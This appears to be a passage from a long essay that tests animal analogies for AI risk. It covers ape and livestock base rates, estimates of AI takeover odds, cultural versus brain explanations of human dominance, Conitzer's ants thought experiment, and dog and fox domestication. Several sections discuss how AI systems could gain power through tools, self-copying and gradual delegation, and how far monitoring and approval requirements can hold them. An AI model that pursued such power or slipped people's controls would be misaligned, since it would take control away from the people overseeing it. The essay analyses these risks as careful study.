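The rate ranges from 0 to 100 percent depending on the class, and a reasonable person might choose any of these classes. Leaving the aurochs out of the count of domesticated animals makes life beside humans look perfectly safe.

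The rate changes just as much with the definition of a bad outcome. If only extinction counts, the rate drops from 100 percent to 0 for the apes, and is 21 percent for the wild relatives of farm animals and about half of one percent for species in general. If a bad outcome means losing control of one's future, the rate is 100 percent for both the apes and the farm animals, since people decide where the apes may live and which cattle may breed. Russell's and Ngo's argument is about losing control, so cattle are no more encouraging than gorillas as an example.

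Even an argument based on "all known species" depends on which species are counted. Biologists have described over two million species, and the IUCN has assessed only about 8 percent of them, which it did not choose at random. About 41 percent of amphibians are threatened, but only about 12 percent of birds. If the count includes every species that has ever lived, more than 99 percent are extinct, but nearly all of those died out before humans existed.

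### Which class fits AI?

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff extended this exercise well beyond animals. His classes included species facing a newly capable competitor, earlier inventions that looked threatening, and consumer products with serious defects. For extinctions caused by a newly capable species, his figures ranged from 0 to 67 percent.

His weighted average for that class was 6.7 percent using an ordinary arithmetic mean and 0.5 percent using a geometric mean, which gives small values more influence. For example, the arithmetic mean of 50 percent and 0.5 percent is about 25 percent, but their geometric mean is only 5 percent. So people who agree on the cases can still disagree more than tenfold about the rate.

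Treating AI as an invention raises another problem, because no invention has ever driven humanity extinct. Freitas-Groff didn't want to conclude that the risk was zero, so he started from a mild assumption about the unknown rate and updated it using the historical record. With no extinctions in *n* cases, his method gives a risk of 0.5/(*n* + 1) for the next one. Nine harmless inventions would put that risk at 5 percent, and 99 would put it at 0.5 percent. The answer depends on whether, for example, nuclear weapons count as one invention or several. His own estimates ranged from 0.6 to 6.3 percent.

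Across all his classes, Freitas-Groff estimated the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. His estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control were higher, from 5 to 60 percent. He calls the work rough and says he weighted the classes partly by intuition. He still thinks it shows that concern about AI doesn't depend on speculation, and that most of the classes don't support a chance of doom above 50 percent. The estimates vary too widely to establish much more than that.

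The great apes resemble humans more than other animals do and have lived beside a species that surpassed them in intelligence. But they are a small and unusual sample of seven species, all large forest animals that breed slowly. One of Freitas-Groff's readers suggested using the other human species instead, since they competed with our ancestors for much the same food and territory. He thought *Homo sapiens* might have caused the extinction of perhaps one of these roughly 18 species, the Neanderthals, but found the evidence too unclear to use.

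The domesticated mammals are a worse guide, because a species joins that class only if people wanted it and kept it alive. Diamond started with 148 large wild plant-eaters that people might have domesticated, and only 14 were. We could expect the same treatment from AI only if we already knew that AI would want to keep us. The class of all species avoids this problem, but most of its members are organisms such as beetles, plants and fish, which have seldom been threatened by a cleverer rival for the same way of life.

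Answering Cotra's question requires a different count, because in her comparison the AI takes the animal's place. The count would cover every kind of animal that people have raised or bred, and would measure how often they turned on their keepers. It would include both retrievers and chimpanzees, and neither could represent the whole group.

All the counts in the table also include many weaker species but only one stronger one, humans, and counting more species would not fix this. The 172,620 assessments provide a good deal of evidence about how humans affect other species, but almost none about how much a different dominant species might vary from humans. A base rate drawn from one dominant species can't show whether an AI system would behave as humans have, so anyone who wants to extend the human record to AI has to explain what about humans produced it.

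## What gave humans their power over chimpanzees

There are two competing explanations for how humans came to dominate the other apes. One is that each human has a better brain, which learns faster, remembers more and plans further ahead. The other is cumulative culture, the knowledge and technology that each generation inherits and improves. Nobody alive could make a mobile phone from scratch, but people can make phones by using what many thousands of others have worked out.

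The chimpanzee analogy works only if AI could have more of whatever gave humans their power. If that power came from better brains, a single system with a better mind might outmatch humanity as humans outmatched chimpanzees. If it came from culture, a brilliant system with no inherited knowledge might achieve very little, and the danger would depend on how quickly AI systems could absorb what people know and add to it.

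Greater intelligence does not by itself give one species power over another. Carlsmith's example was chimpanzees and mice, and a contributor to the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* adds that chimpanzees live alongside leopards and often lose to them.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres in Africa and Indonesia. Most were older than the children, and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days.

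Some tasks concerned physical things, such as tracking a reward as its hiding place moved, judging which of two amounts was larger, or using a stick to reach food. The social tasks included copying the solution to a puzzle, following someone's gaze, and working out what a person was trying and failing to do. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds of task by about the same amount.

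| Average share correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding goals and gaze | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks, although a child of that age already has a brain more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's. On the one task that required using a tool, 74 percent of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23 percent of the children. Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that young humans stand out for their skill at learning from others, which they use to absorb everything else their group knows.

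The social result depends heavily on one task, learning by watching, which had only three trials per participant. The overall social score is the average of the three rows below it. Without the row for this task, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20, which is still large. The children were also better at physical tasks that involved a hidden cause, such as telling from a rattle which container held the reward. Herrmann and colleagues therefore accept that the special human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

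The study compared toddlers with apes that were further along in their development. The toddlers will later learn algebra and the chimpanzees won't, but this could be because human brains keep improving or because children go to school. The results show that skill at learning from others appears early in life, but not how much of an adult's ability comes from it.

### The chimpanzee that beat the students

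A famous experiment seemed to show that chimpanzees have better brains than humans in at least one respect. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) describes a game in which five numerals appeared at random places on a touch screen and then turned into white squares. The player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. The numerals stayed visible for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, the shortest of which is too brief for the eyes to search the screen.

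Nine university students got about 80 percent of the sequences right at the longest exposure but about 40 percent at the shortest, according to Science News' *Chimp Champ*. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu got nearly 80 percent right at both exposures. His mother, Ai, did worse than the students.

But Ayumu had practised for a long time, and was compared with students who hadn't practised at all. He had started learning the order of the numerals when he was four, and had played an easier version of the memory game before the final test. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) let two people practise, and their accuracy matched Ayumu's. Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two students, who then substantially outperformed him. By then the original claim had spread widely. In *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Jason Collins admits that he was still repeating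 it on his blog in 2012.

Ayumu may still be better than people at harder versions. For *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan put a similar game online, and about 170 people played it. With five numerals at the shortest exposure, 66 of them came within 5 percent of Ayumu's score, but their numerals always ran from 1 without gaps, which made the game easier. With nine numerals, players succeeded in only 3 percent of attempts, whereas Matsuzawa has reported chimpanzees getting eight right about 80 percent of the time. Half the players made 24 attempts or fewer, so practice wasn't equal in this comparison either.

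Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, reviewed a wider range of experiments. They estimate that a chimpanzee can hold about two items in mind while working with them, compared with about seven for an adult human, and that chimpanzees perform about as well as children of four or five. The figure of two was first inferred from how chimpanzees crack nuts, so it is less precise than it sounds. If it is roughly right, individual brains account for part of the human advantage, because someone who can keep more steps in mind can make more complicated things. This is compatible with the cultural explanation, which claims only that individual intelligence was not enough to give humans their power.

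### Do chimpanzees have cumulative culture?

Chimpanzees have traditions. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, a review from May 2025, reports archaeological evidence that they have cracked nuts with stone hammers for over 4,000 years. Over the same period, people went from making bronze axes to building nuclear reactors.

Some researchers think apes never copy techniques from each other. On this view, known as the zone of latent solutions, each chimpanzee reinvents behaviour that any chimpanzee could invent, perhaps helped by seeing where others find food. If so, chimpanzee culture could never get beyond what one animal can work out alone.

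In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) tested this view at a sanctuary in Zambia. They gave two groups, 66 chimpanzees in all, a box that released food if a chimpanzee fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a drawer, held it open while putting the ball inside, and pushed the drawer shut. The chimpanzees had the box and about 75 balls for three months. Each group once broke off the lid and ate the peanuts inside, but no chimpanzee got food by using the drawer.

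The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch her during 39 two-hour sessions. Fourteen of the others learned the trick. It was still hard to learn, and one chimpanzee saw 406 successful turns without learning it. The researchers lost their recordings of hundreds of attempts from the first three months in a theft at the university, so their claim that no chimpanzee solved the box alone relies partly on what they saw at the time.

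The experiment is good evidence that chimpanzees can learn from each other a technique they had failed to invent. It doesn't show that they have cumulative culture, because no chimpanzee improved on the technique. This kind of learning can't be what set humans apart, since *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024) reports it in an insect with a tiny brain.

Better evidence of accumulation comes from other animals. When people moved bighorn sheep to areas where earlier herds had died out, the sheep did not migrate at first. Over several generations, they migrated further and got better at finding fresh grass on higher slopes. Japanese macaques began washing sweet potatoes in fresh water in 1953, and within a decade they were dipping them in the sea between bites, possibly for the flavour. *The evolution of the concepts of ‘primate culture’ in Western science*,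 a review from February 2026, cites researchers who call this cumulative culture "at least in a simple form," but says the question is still central to the field.

*Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees* (2025) describes the main differences between chimpanzee and human culture as ones of mechanism and scale. Humans imitate each other more exactly, and they experiment, invent and spread their inventions faster. If that is right, humans have vastly more of a capacity that other animals have to a small degree.

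### Human brains came long before human dominance

The biggest problem for the view that better brains explain human power is that most of the growth in that power came after the brain had stopped changing much. Fossil skulls show that human brains were about as large as ours some 300,000 years ago and reached their modern shape between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, writing a little over 5,000 years ago, and the industrial revolution less than 300 years ago.

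*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* quotes the writer David Chapman, who goes further and says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. That is an exaggeration, because people had fire and spears long before they had farms, and they reached Australia while still hunter-gatherers. But Chapman is surely right that the industrial revolution did not happen because people were born cleverer than before.

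A defender of the brain explanation could say that knowledge compounds, so we should expect a long, slow start from a species that had only just become clever enough to accumulate it. This is a reasonable explanation of the delay, but anyone who gives it concedes that accumulated knowledge, rather than the brain alone, made people powerful.

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes cases in which people had the same kind of brain but different knowledge. In the 1820s, an epidemic among the Inuit of northwest Greenland killed many of the older people who knew how to make things. The survivors couldn't build kayaks or bows until other Inuit arrived about 40 years later and taught them. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills died of hunger and illness in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had long lived. The explorers ate a local plant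 called nardoo, but they hadn't learned the full method of preparing it safely.

Henrich argues that brains and culture shaped each other. Once people depended on skills such as cooking, those who were better at learning from others left more descendants. Cooking also made food easier to digest, which freed energy for a larger brain. Chimpanzee brains didn't evolve this way, so no amount of schooling would make a chimpanzee a physicist. The evidence fits best with the view that human brains made cumulative culture possible, and that culture then gave humans most of their power over chimpanzees.

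### Steps that happen only once

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), the philosopher Magnus Vinding used this history to argue that AI's relation to humans will not be like humans' relation to chimpanzees. He repeats the mistaken claim that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

Vinding says that humans have symbolic language, with which they can state a theory and pass it on, and technology that improves from one generation to the next, while chimpanzees have neither. He thinks that acquiring each was a step from zero to one, and that nobody can take these steps twice. People can already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so a more intelligent being could improve the prediction only slightly, whereas a chimpanzee can't make one. Humanity also harvests hundreds of quintillions of joules of energy every year. An AI system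 might harvest more, but people increase the amount every year too.

The economist Robin Hanson, whom Vinding quotes, makes a similar point in reply to the idea that we will understand future machines no better than goldfish understand us. Goldfish don't understand people, Hanson says, because they seem unable to understand anything in the abstract. People can think abstractly, and sciences such as psychology and computer science apply to many possible minds, including minds more capable than our own. The writer Ramez Naam adds that we can already calculate the limits of a computer as large as the solar system, such as how long its messages would take to reach another star.

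Hanson and Naam are probably right that people could understand a superintelligence far better than chimpanzees understand people. But a general understanding of something gives limited control over it. An amateur can follow a book on a grandmaster's games and still lose to her every time. Likewise, people could know that messages between stars can't travel faster than light and still know very little about what a superintelligence intended to do next week.

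Vinding's assumption that other animals have zero cumulative culture is also doubtful. If sheep and macaques improve even slightly on what they learn from earlier generations, then humans became dominant through a difference of degree, however enormous, and AI might become dominant in the same way. Differences of degree have certainly been enough for some humans to overpower others. At the battle of Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and artillery killed about 12,000 opponents and lost about 50 men. Both sides had language and cumulative technology, and each had a fair idea of what the other wanted.

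AI might also be able to take further steps that humans can't. One contributor to the online discussion suggests that being able to copy oneself, and potentially live forever, might be one. Nobody has shown that it is, but people's inability to invent language a second time doesn't rule out other steps of comparable importance.

Vinding's argument is more convincing against the fear that one machine will leap ahead of everyone else. People who attribute human success to individual brains tend to expect a similar leap from an improvement to a single AI system. If human power came from many people exchanging ideas and building on old tools, then one clever machine working alone is a less likely threat. Vinding thinks that worrying too much about one kind of risk leads people to neglect others, and he doesn't offer his argument as a reason for complacency.

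### How far above humans could AI go?

People who compare humans with chimpanzees sometimes put all minds on a single scale. In the version Vinding discusses, a chimpanzee scores 60, the average person 98 and Einstein 100, while a future AI system might score hundreds of points more. He tests this picture against chess, where players have numerical ratings under a system called Elo. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If two players' ratings differ by *D*, the weaker player can expect to score this share of the points:

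1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

Vinding puts an early beginner's chess rating at about 300 and an "expert" rating between 2000 and 2199. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and estimates for the best possible player are around 3600.

| Weaker player | Stronger player | Approximate gap | Weaker player's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | Best human | 2,600 | 1 in 3 million |
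| Expert | Best human | 800 | 1% |
| Best human | Perfect player | 700 | 1.7% |

On these figures, the best human chess player is much closer to perfect play than to a beginner. On the single scale, the best human would be closer to the beginner, because all humans sit close together with a vast space above them. Chess suggests that human abilities cover a wider range than the scale implies.

The last row is less reassuring than Vinding suggests. With a gap of 700 points, the formula gives the weaker player an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^1.75), or about 1.7 percent, close to the 1.5 percent he quotes. That could mean three or four draws in 100 games and no wins. So the best human could be near the top of the scale and still lose almost every game to something slightly higher, and being that close would be little comfort in a struggle for control.

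Chess also limits what skill can achieve, in a way that other activities may not. The rules fix every legal move, so even a perfect player can't invent a new piece or move twice in a row. Scientists and engineers often succeed by finding methods that nobody knew were available. Physics limits what they can do, but there is no reason to think those limits are close to present human ability.

Vinding also measures the range by how long computers took to cross it. They could beat a human novice at chess in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997, by which time computing power had grown about a millionfold. AI has improved much faster at mathematics. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o, its main model in mid-2024, solved about 13 percent of the problems in a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. In July 2025, systems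 from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the Olympiad itself, enough for a gold medal, which about one contestant in ten wins. In 2026, AI systems solved research problems that professional mathematicians had left open, including some posed by Paul Erdős.

The four decades that AI took to cross the human range in chess are a poor guide to how long people will have to prepare in other fields. Even a wide range of human ability gives people little time if AI systems can cross it in two years. The faster crossing in mathematics doesn't prove that the human range is narrower there than in chess, because developers had far more money and computing power in 2025 than chess programmers had in 1975.

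### Power through technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people should ask about power instead of ranking minds by intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that humans have gained it through technology. Modern people differ little from ancient people in biology, but they can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another technology that can increase human power. On this view, comparing an AI system with one unaided person is misleading, because people will have AI tools of their own.

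They expect AI to keep becoming more capable, but they don't think capability has to turn into power. People can limit what each system can access, monitor what it does and require human approval for important decisions. They are right that a system can be capable without being powerful, since one that can design a bridge still needs somebody to supply the steel and pour the concrete.

But AI systems could use technology too, as Carlsmith pointed out, if someone gives them the tools or they find a way to get them. People have a strong reason to provide the tools, because an assistant that can send emails and run programs is more useful than one that can only give advice. Whether AI remains a normal technology therefore depends on how firmly people keep control of it, which is also Russell and Ngo's concern.

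The cultural explanation may strengthen the worry. Early humans had good brains but very little accumulated knowledge, and their descendants took hundreds of thousands of years to build it up. A language model doesn't have to repeat that process, because its developers train it on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. One contributor to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* says that such models take advantage of a "culture overhang," and doubts that today's computers and code would have achieved much in 1950, when there was no internet to learn from.

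AI systems can also share what they learn more easily than people can. Another contributor notes that a human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train, whereas copying an AI system might take seconds or minutes, and every copy would have the same skills. Backups also protect against the kind of loss the Greenland Inuit suffered when the few people who knew about kayaks died.

These advantages have limits. Much human skill has never been written down, and the Inuit recovered the kayak by learning from people who could build one. A million copies of one system might also share the same blind spots, whereas human culture grew because many different people tried different things. Human culture also includes power stations, factories and governments, and a system could know how to run a power station without having access to one.

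If culture explains human power, the main danger is probably a large population of AI systems rather than one isolated genius. These systems would already have much of humanity's knowledge, and people might gradually let them take over the research, engineering and administration that humans rely on to keep their power. This would probably take longer than a sudden takeover by a single machine, so people would have more chances to notice it. They would also have more reasons to let it continue, because each step might be useful at the time.

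### What the ants could not ask for

Even an AI system that wanted to do as people asked might have options that nobody had thought to ask about. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer illustrates this problem by imagining that ants have somehow made humans serve them. He writes short memoirs by these humans, each loyal to the ants in a different way.

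In the first case, the humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. When the ants begin dying of a disease, the humans don't know what to do, because the ants wanted help only with tasks they understood and the humans never developed medicine. In the second case, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on huge farms, release them beside the colonies and then kill them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

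Later memoirs try to avoid both mistakes. In one, the humans may study whatever they like but may take only actions that the ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. In another, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything humans do. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel close to the speed of light, so that time would pass more slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop. Its members disagree about this, and the ants can't settle it.

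If the ants limit the humans to actions that ants can understand, they lose most of the help humans could give. If they don't, they can no longer judge whether the humans are helping. Conitzer thinks people would face the same choice with an AI system as far above them as humans are above ants, even if they had worked out how to get it to follow instructions.

Hanson and Vinding would deny that any AI system could be as far above us as we are above ants, because people can think abstractly and ants can't. Conitzer considers a version of this reply, in which people could learn to understand anything important if they had enough time and help. He doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that, and points out that people still have no good intuitive picture of quantum physics a century after its discovery. But physicists use quantum theory to make extremely accurate predictions, and engineers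 use it to build lasers and computer chips. The example therefore also supports Hanson and Vinding, because it shows that people can use mathematics, which ants don't have, to work with things they can't picture.

But AI could put people in serious danger even if they understood it far better than ants understand humans. A good physicist in 1900 could have understood an atomic bomb if somebody had explained it, but no general in 1900 could have planned a defence against one. AI systems that did several decades of research in a year could leave everyone just as unable to defend themselves, even if people could understand each discovery once they had time to study it.

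## What dogs, foxes and hand-raised apes show about shaping behaviour

Boudry and Friederich's view that people bred dogs to be friendly is a fair account of the last few thousand years, but it may be wrong about how dogs began. Wolves started turning into dogs when all humans were still hunter-gatherers, and the people involved probably didn't foresee the result. The clearest evidence of how deliberate selection can change an animal's temperament comes from a fox experiment that began in the Soviet Union in the 1950s.

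### When wolves became dogs

Two ancient DNA studies published in March 2026 give the firmest dates for early dogs. *Dogs were widely distributed across western Eurasia during the Palaeolithic* (Marsh, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) identified a dog from about 15,800 years ago at Pınarbaşı in Turkey and another from about 14,300 years ago in Gough's Cave in England. *Genomic history of early dogs in Europe* (Bergström, Furtwängler and colleagues, 2026) tested 216 bones and teeth and confirmed a dog from about 14,200 years ago at Kesslerloch in Switzerland. Before these studies, the oldest dog confirmed from its full genome was about 10,900 years old.

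Dogs must have existed for some time before that. The Kesslerloch dog was already more closely related to later European dogs than to Asian ones, and Bergström and colleagues think dogs would have needed several thousand years to diverge that far. *Living Technology*, an article about the origin of sled dogs, puts the split between the ancestors of dogs and those of living wolves at perhaps 20,000 to 40,000 years ago. But the ancestors of dogs could have lived as ordinary wolves long after that split, so its date doesn't show when dogs were domesticated.

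Archaeologists once identified much older remains as dogs, including one animal from about 34,000 years ago at Goyet in Belgium and another from about 28,500 years ago at Předmostí in the Czech Republic. They relied on the shape of the bones, but DNA has since shown that both animals were wolves from populations that later died out. The mistake is easy to make because the first dogs probably had the same skeletons as wolves, and differences in behaviour leave no archaeological trace (University of Oxford, 2026).

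The remains show that people and dogs were close by then. At Pınarbaşı, people buried puppies near their own dead, and chemical traces in the puppies' bones suggest that their mothers ate fish, which people there probably caught in nets. At Gough's Cave, people pierced a dead dog's jawbone and also cut and engraved human bones. Neither study could establish where wolves first became dogs, or whether this happened more than once.

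### Scraps or puppies

There are two main accounts of how wolves became dogs. In one, wolves domesticated themselves. They came to hunters' camps to eat scraps, and those that were less afraid of people got more food and raised more young. After many generations, people noticed that the camp wolves made good guards and began to favour the most useful. In the other, people took wolf pups from their dens and raised them as pets. Most of the pups left or became unwelcome as they grew up, but the friendliest stayed and bred.

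Serpell (2021), in *Commensalism or Cross-Species Adoption?*, argues that dogs descend from wolves kept as pets rather than from wolves that scavenged human scraps. He doubts that there were enough scraps, since fewer than 30,000 people may have lived in all of Europe at the height of the last Ice Age, and a wolf needs about three kilograms of meat a day to breed successfully. Recent hunter-gatherers also avoid leaving remains for scavengers. A wolf that has only lost its fear of people is also dangerous. Between 1987 and 2000, wolves that had got used to campers' food attacked people five times in one Canadian park. Serpell distinguishes these wolves from tame ones, which seek out people's company because they have bonded with them.

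Serpell's own account has to explain how anyone could live with a pet wolf. To raise one that reliably accepts people, modern keepers have to take it from its mother before it is three weeks old and bottle-feed it. Even then, it often grows into a difficult adult. He replies that some hunter-gatherers have breast-fed wild pups, and that a roaming, nervous wolf would cause less trouble in a remote camp than in a modern town.

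*The human-initiated model of wolf domestication* supports the view that dogs began as pets by pointing out that Aboriginal Australians often raised dingo pups and were fond of them. But the dingoes usually went back to the wild as adults, so keeping pets does not always lead to domestication. Serpell suggests that Ice Age hunters could feed grown wolves because they had more lean meat in winter than they could digest. He admits that his case relies heavily on recent peoples, who may have treated animals differently from people in the Ice Age.

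Another objection to the scavenging account is that wolves could not have evolved so fast without breeders. Elzinga, Kulwicki and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid evolution of prehistoric dogs from wolves by natural and sexual selection*, tested this by simulating about 500 wolves over 15,000 years. They gave each wolf a score from 0 to 1 for how well it tolerated people. High scorers were better at getting food from humans, low scorers were better at getting food in the wild, and wolves that got neither starved.

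The population split into a wary group and a tolerant group in 74 percent of runs if the simulated wolves preferred mates with scores close to their own. It never split if they mated at random, because most pups had scores between those of their parents, which kept blending the two groups. In these runs, human scraps made up either a steady 15 percent of the food supply or a share that rose from nothing to 30 percent, and the result depended heavily on this amount. When the researchers tried a much wider range of settings, still with wolves that preferred similar mates, the population split in fewer than 7 percent of runs. The simulation therefore weakens the objection about time but makes the shortage of scraps look more serious.

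The two accounts have different implications for the argument between Boudry and Hendrycks. If people raised pups and kept the friendliest, human choice shaped dogs almost from the start, as Boudry and Friederich suppose. If wolves fed on human scraps, natural selection produced the first tolerant wolves without a breeder, because tolerating people helped them get food. That would be a counterexample to the idea that natural selection always favours hostility. But in that case the wolves were tolerant because humans had food they wanted and were dangerous to fight, and they might not have stayed tolerant if either had changed.

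### How much of it anyone intended

Serpell thinks domestication was unintentional at first, because nobody could have foreseen what dogs would be good for. Charles Darwin called this kind of process unconscious selection. People keep the animals they like best and get rid of the others, which changes the breed even though they don't intend it to.

It is hard to say when people took control of dogs' mating, the usual test of domestication. Marsh and colleagues found that dogs had largely stopped interbreeding with wolves by about 15,000 years ago, even though the two lived in the same regions, whereas pigs and cattle mated extensively with wild boar and aurochs after farmers brought them to Europe. People may have kept dogs and wolves apart, or dogs may have lived in camps and mated with each other. Biologists also disagree about the test. *Back to the Future*, a review of wolf behaviour,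 quotes a definition that requires only that one species have "a significant degree of influence" over another's reproduction and care.

Breeding for particular jobs came later. Remains from Zhokhov Island in the Siberian Arctic suggest that people had sled dogs about 9,500 years ago. According to a 2018 book review in The New York Review of Books, selection for particular traits intensified about 4,000 years ago, when the first recognisable breeds appeared, including dogs built like greyhounds. People have lived with dogs for at least 15,000 years, but most modern breeds date only from the nineteenth century, when clubs began to write down what each breed should look like and to register pedigrees.

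Nobody recorded which wolves people first kept, or how the rejected ones behaved. The Soviet fox experiment did have records, a fixed rule for choosing parents and a comparison group.

### Belyaev's foxes

The Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev wanted to know whether selection for tameness alone could account for the changes seen in domesticated animals. Genetics was dangerous to study then, because Stalin had backed Trofim Lysenko, who rejected it. Belyaev's brother, also a geneticist, had been executed in 1937. According to The New York Review of Books, Belyaev at first passed off his research as an attempt to increase production on fur farms.

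Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the experiment from the beginning and later ran it, described the method in *American Scientist* in 1999. The founding stock was 30 males and 100 females, most from a fur farm in Estonia. Starting when each pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand every month while trying to stroke it. When the foxes were seven or eight months old, the team sorted them into classes by tameness. The least tame fled or bit, those in the middle let people handle them but showed no pleasure in it, and the tamest wagged their tails and whined for attention.

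The team usually let only 4 or 5 percent of the male foxes and about 20 percent of the females breed. They did not train the foxes, and gave them little human contact apart from the tests, so that any tameness would come from their genes. By the sixth generation, some pups were so eager for human company that the team had to add a new class, the "elite", for pups that whimpered to attract people and licked them as dogs do.

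| Generation | Share of foxes in the elite class |
|---|---|
| 6 | About 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 35% |
| 30 to 35 (late 1990s) | 70–80% |

The team also tested whether pups learned tameness from their mothers by transferring embryos from ordinary foxes into tame females. From these and other tests, they concluded that the difference in tameness was genetic. From 1970 they used the same method to breed a second line for aggression towards people, and those foxes became more aggressive, which showed that the method did not inherently produce friendly animals.

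### The breeder's equation

How fast a population changes under selection depends on how strict the breeders are and on how much of the difference between animals passes to their offspring. The breeder's equation combines the two:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

The selection differential, *S*, is how far the chosen parents' average is above the population's. Heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation between animals that comes from genetic differences they can pass on. The response, *R*, is how far the offspring's average is above the original population's.

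Trut estimated that about 35 percent of the variation in how the foxes reacted to people was genetic. If the foxes on a farm average 4 on a scale of tameness, and the breeder mates only foxes that average 6, the parents are 2 points tamer than the farm average. Their offspring will be 0.35 × 2 = 0.7 points tamer than that average, at 4.7. The parents' other 1.3 points came from things they could not pass on, such as a quiet cage or a good mood on the day of the test.

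Even a gain of 0.7 adds up, because each generation starts from the average the last one reached. If the breeder keeps choosing parents 2 points above the current average, and heritability stays the same, the fifth generation will average 7.5. An ordinary fox will then be tamer than the parents chosen at the start. Selection can in this way produce animals unlike any in the founding stock.

The equation also gives a rough prediction for the real foxes. If tameness follows a bell curve, the top 5 percent of males average about 2.1 standard deviations (a measure of how widely animals are spread around the average) above the mean, and the top 20 percent of females about 1.4. The parents therefore average about 1.7, and multiplying by 0.35 predicts a gain of 0.6 standard deviations per generation. The rise in elite foxes from 2 to 18 percent between the sixth and tenth generations corresponds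 to a gain of about 0.3 per generation, half the prediction. This is not surprising, because breeders also have to avoid mating close relatives, and tameness tests can be inaccurate.

Selection can work only on differences that parents pass on. If all the foxes had been genetically identical, heritability would have been zero and selective breeding would have had no effect. Selection also acts on what the breeder measures, which here was how a fox behaved when a person put a hand into its cage.

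### Had people bred the foxes before?

The experiment became famous partly because some of the foxes also developed floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats, although the team had selected only for tameness. *Why Anthropologists Should Study Dogs* says that researchers since Darwin have noticed traits like these recurring in domesticated animals, a pattern known as the domestication syndrome. The experiment seemed to show that selecting for tameness produced the whole set of traits.

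In 2019 Kathryn Lord, Greger Larson, Raymond Coppinger and Elinor Karlsson challenged this in *Trends in Ecology & Evolution*. They traced the foxes' ancestry to fur farms on Prince Edward Island, Canada, where farmers had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Photographs from the 1920s show farm foxes there that were already tame enough to handle, some with white patches. Belyaev had therefore not started with wild animals. Some of the traits that seemed to result from his selection might already have been present in the founders, and could have become common by chance in a small population. Lord and her colleagues also found little evidence that domesticated species share a single syndrome.

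Trut and two colleagues replied that breeding foxes for fur on a farm is very different from breeding them for tameness, and that most of the founding foxes still feared people or attacked them. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder argued that the critics had set too strict a standard for the syndrome, because nobody should expect every domesticated species to have every trait.

Figures that Trut published in 1999 partly support each side. About 12 percent of the tame line had a white patch on the head, compared with 0.7 percent of unselected farm foxes, and about 9 percent had a curled tail, compared with 0.8 percent. Both groups came from farm stock, so the founders' history alone can't explain such large differences, though chance and inbreeding in the smaller group might. Floppy ears, the best-known trait, were almost equally rare in both groups, at 0.23 percent of the tame line and 0.17 percent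 of the other foxes.

The dispute over ears and tails matters little for the comparison with bred dogs, which is about behaviour. Lord and her colleagues did not deny that selection had made the foxes tamer. But ten generations may be too short an estimate for turning a wild fox into a friendly one, because farmers had bred foxes for more than half a century before the experiment, and the most panicky animals probably left fewer young.

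### Do dogs understand what people want?

A fox can enjoy being stroked without understanding anything about people. Some researchers think selection gave dogs an ability to understand people as well as friendliness towards them. In the usual test, an experimenter hides food under one of two containers and points to the right one. An animal that ignores the gesture will choose correctly about half the time.

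Brian Hare and his colleagues reported in *Science* in 2002 that dogs did better on tests of this kind than chimpanzees or wolves raised by people. Puppies only a few weeks old did well even with little human contact. Hare concluded that dogs had acquired the skill during domestication, rather than from growing up in human homes or by inheriting it from wolves. In 2005 his team tested pups from Belyaev's tame line. The pups followed pointing about as well as dog puppies did, and better than ordinary farm foxes, though nobody had selected them for it. The skill may have come with the loss of fear, since an animal that isn't frightened of a hand can pay attention to where it is pointing.

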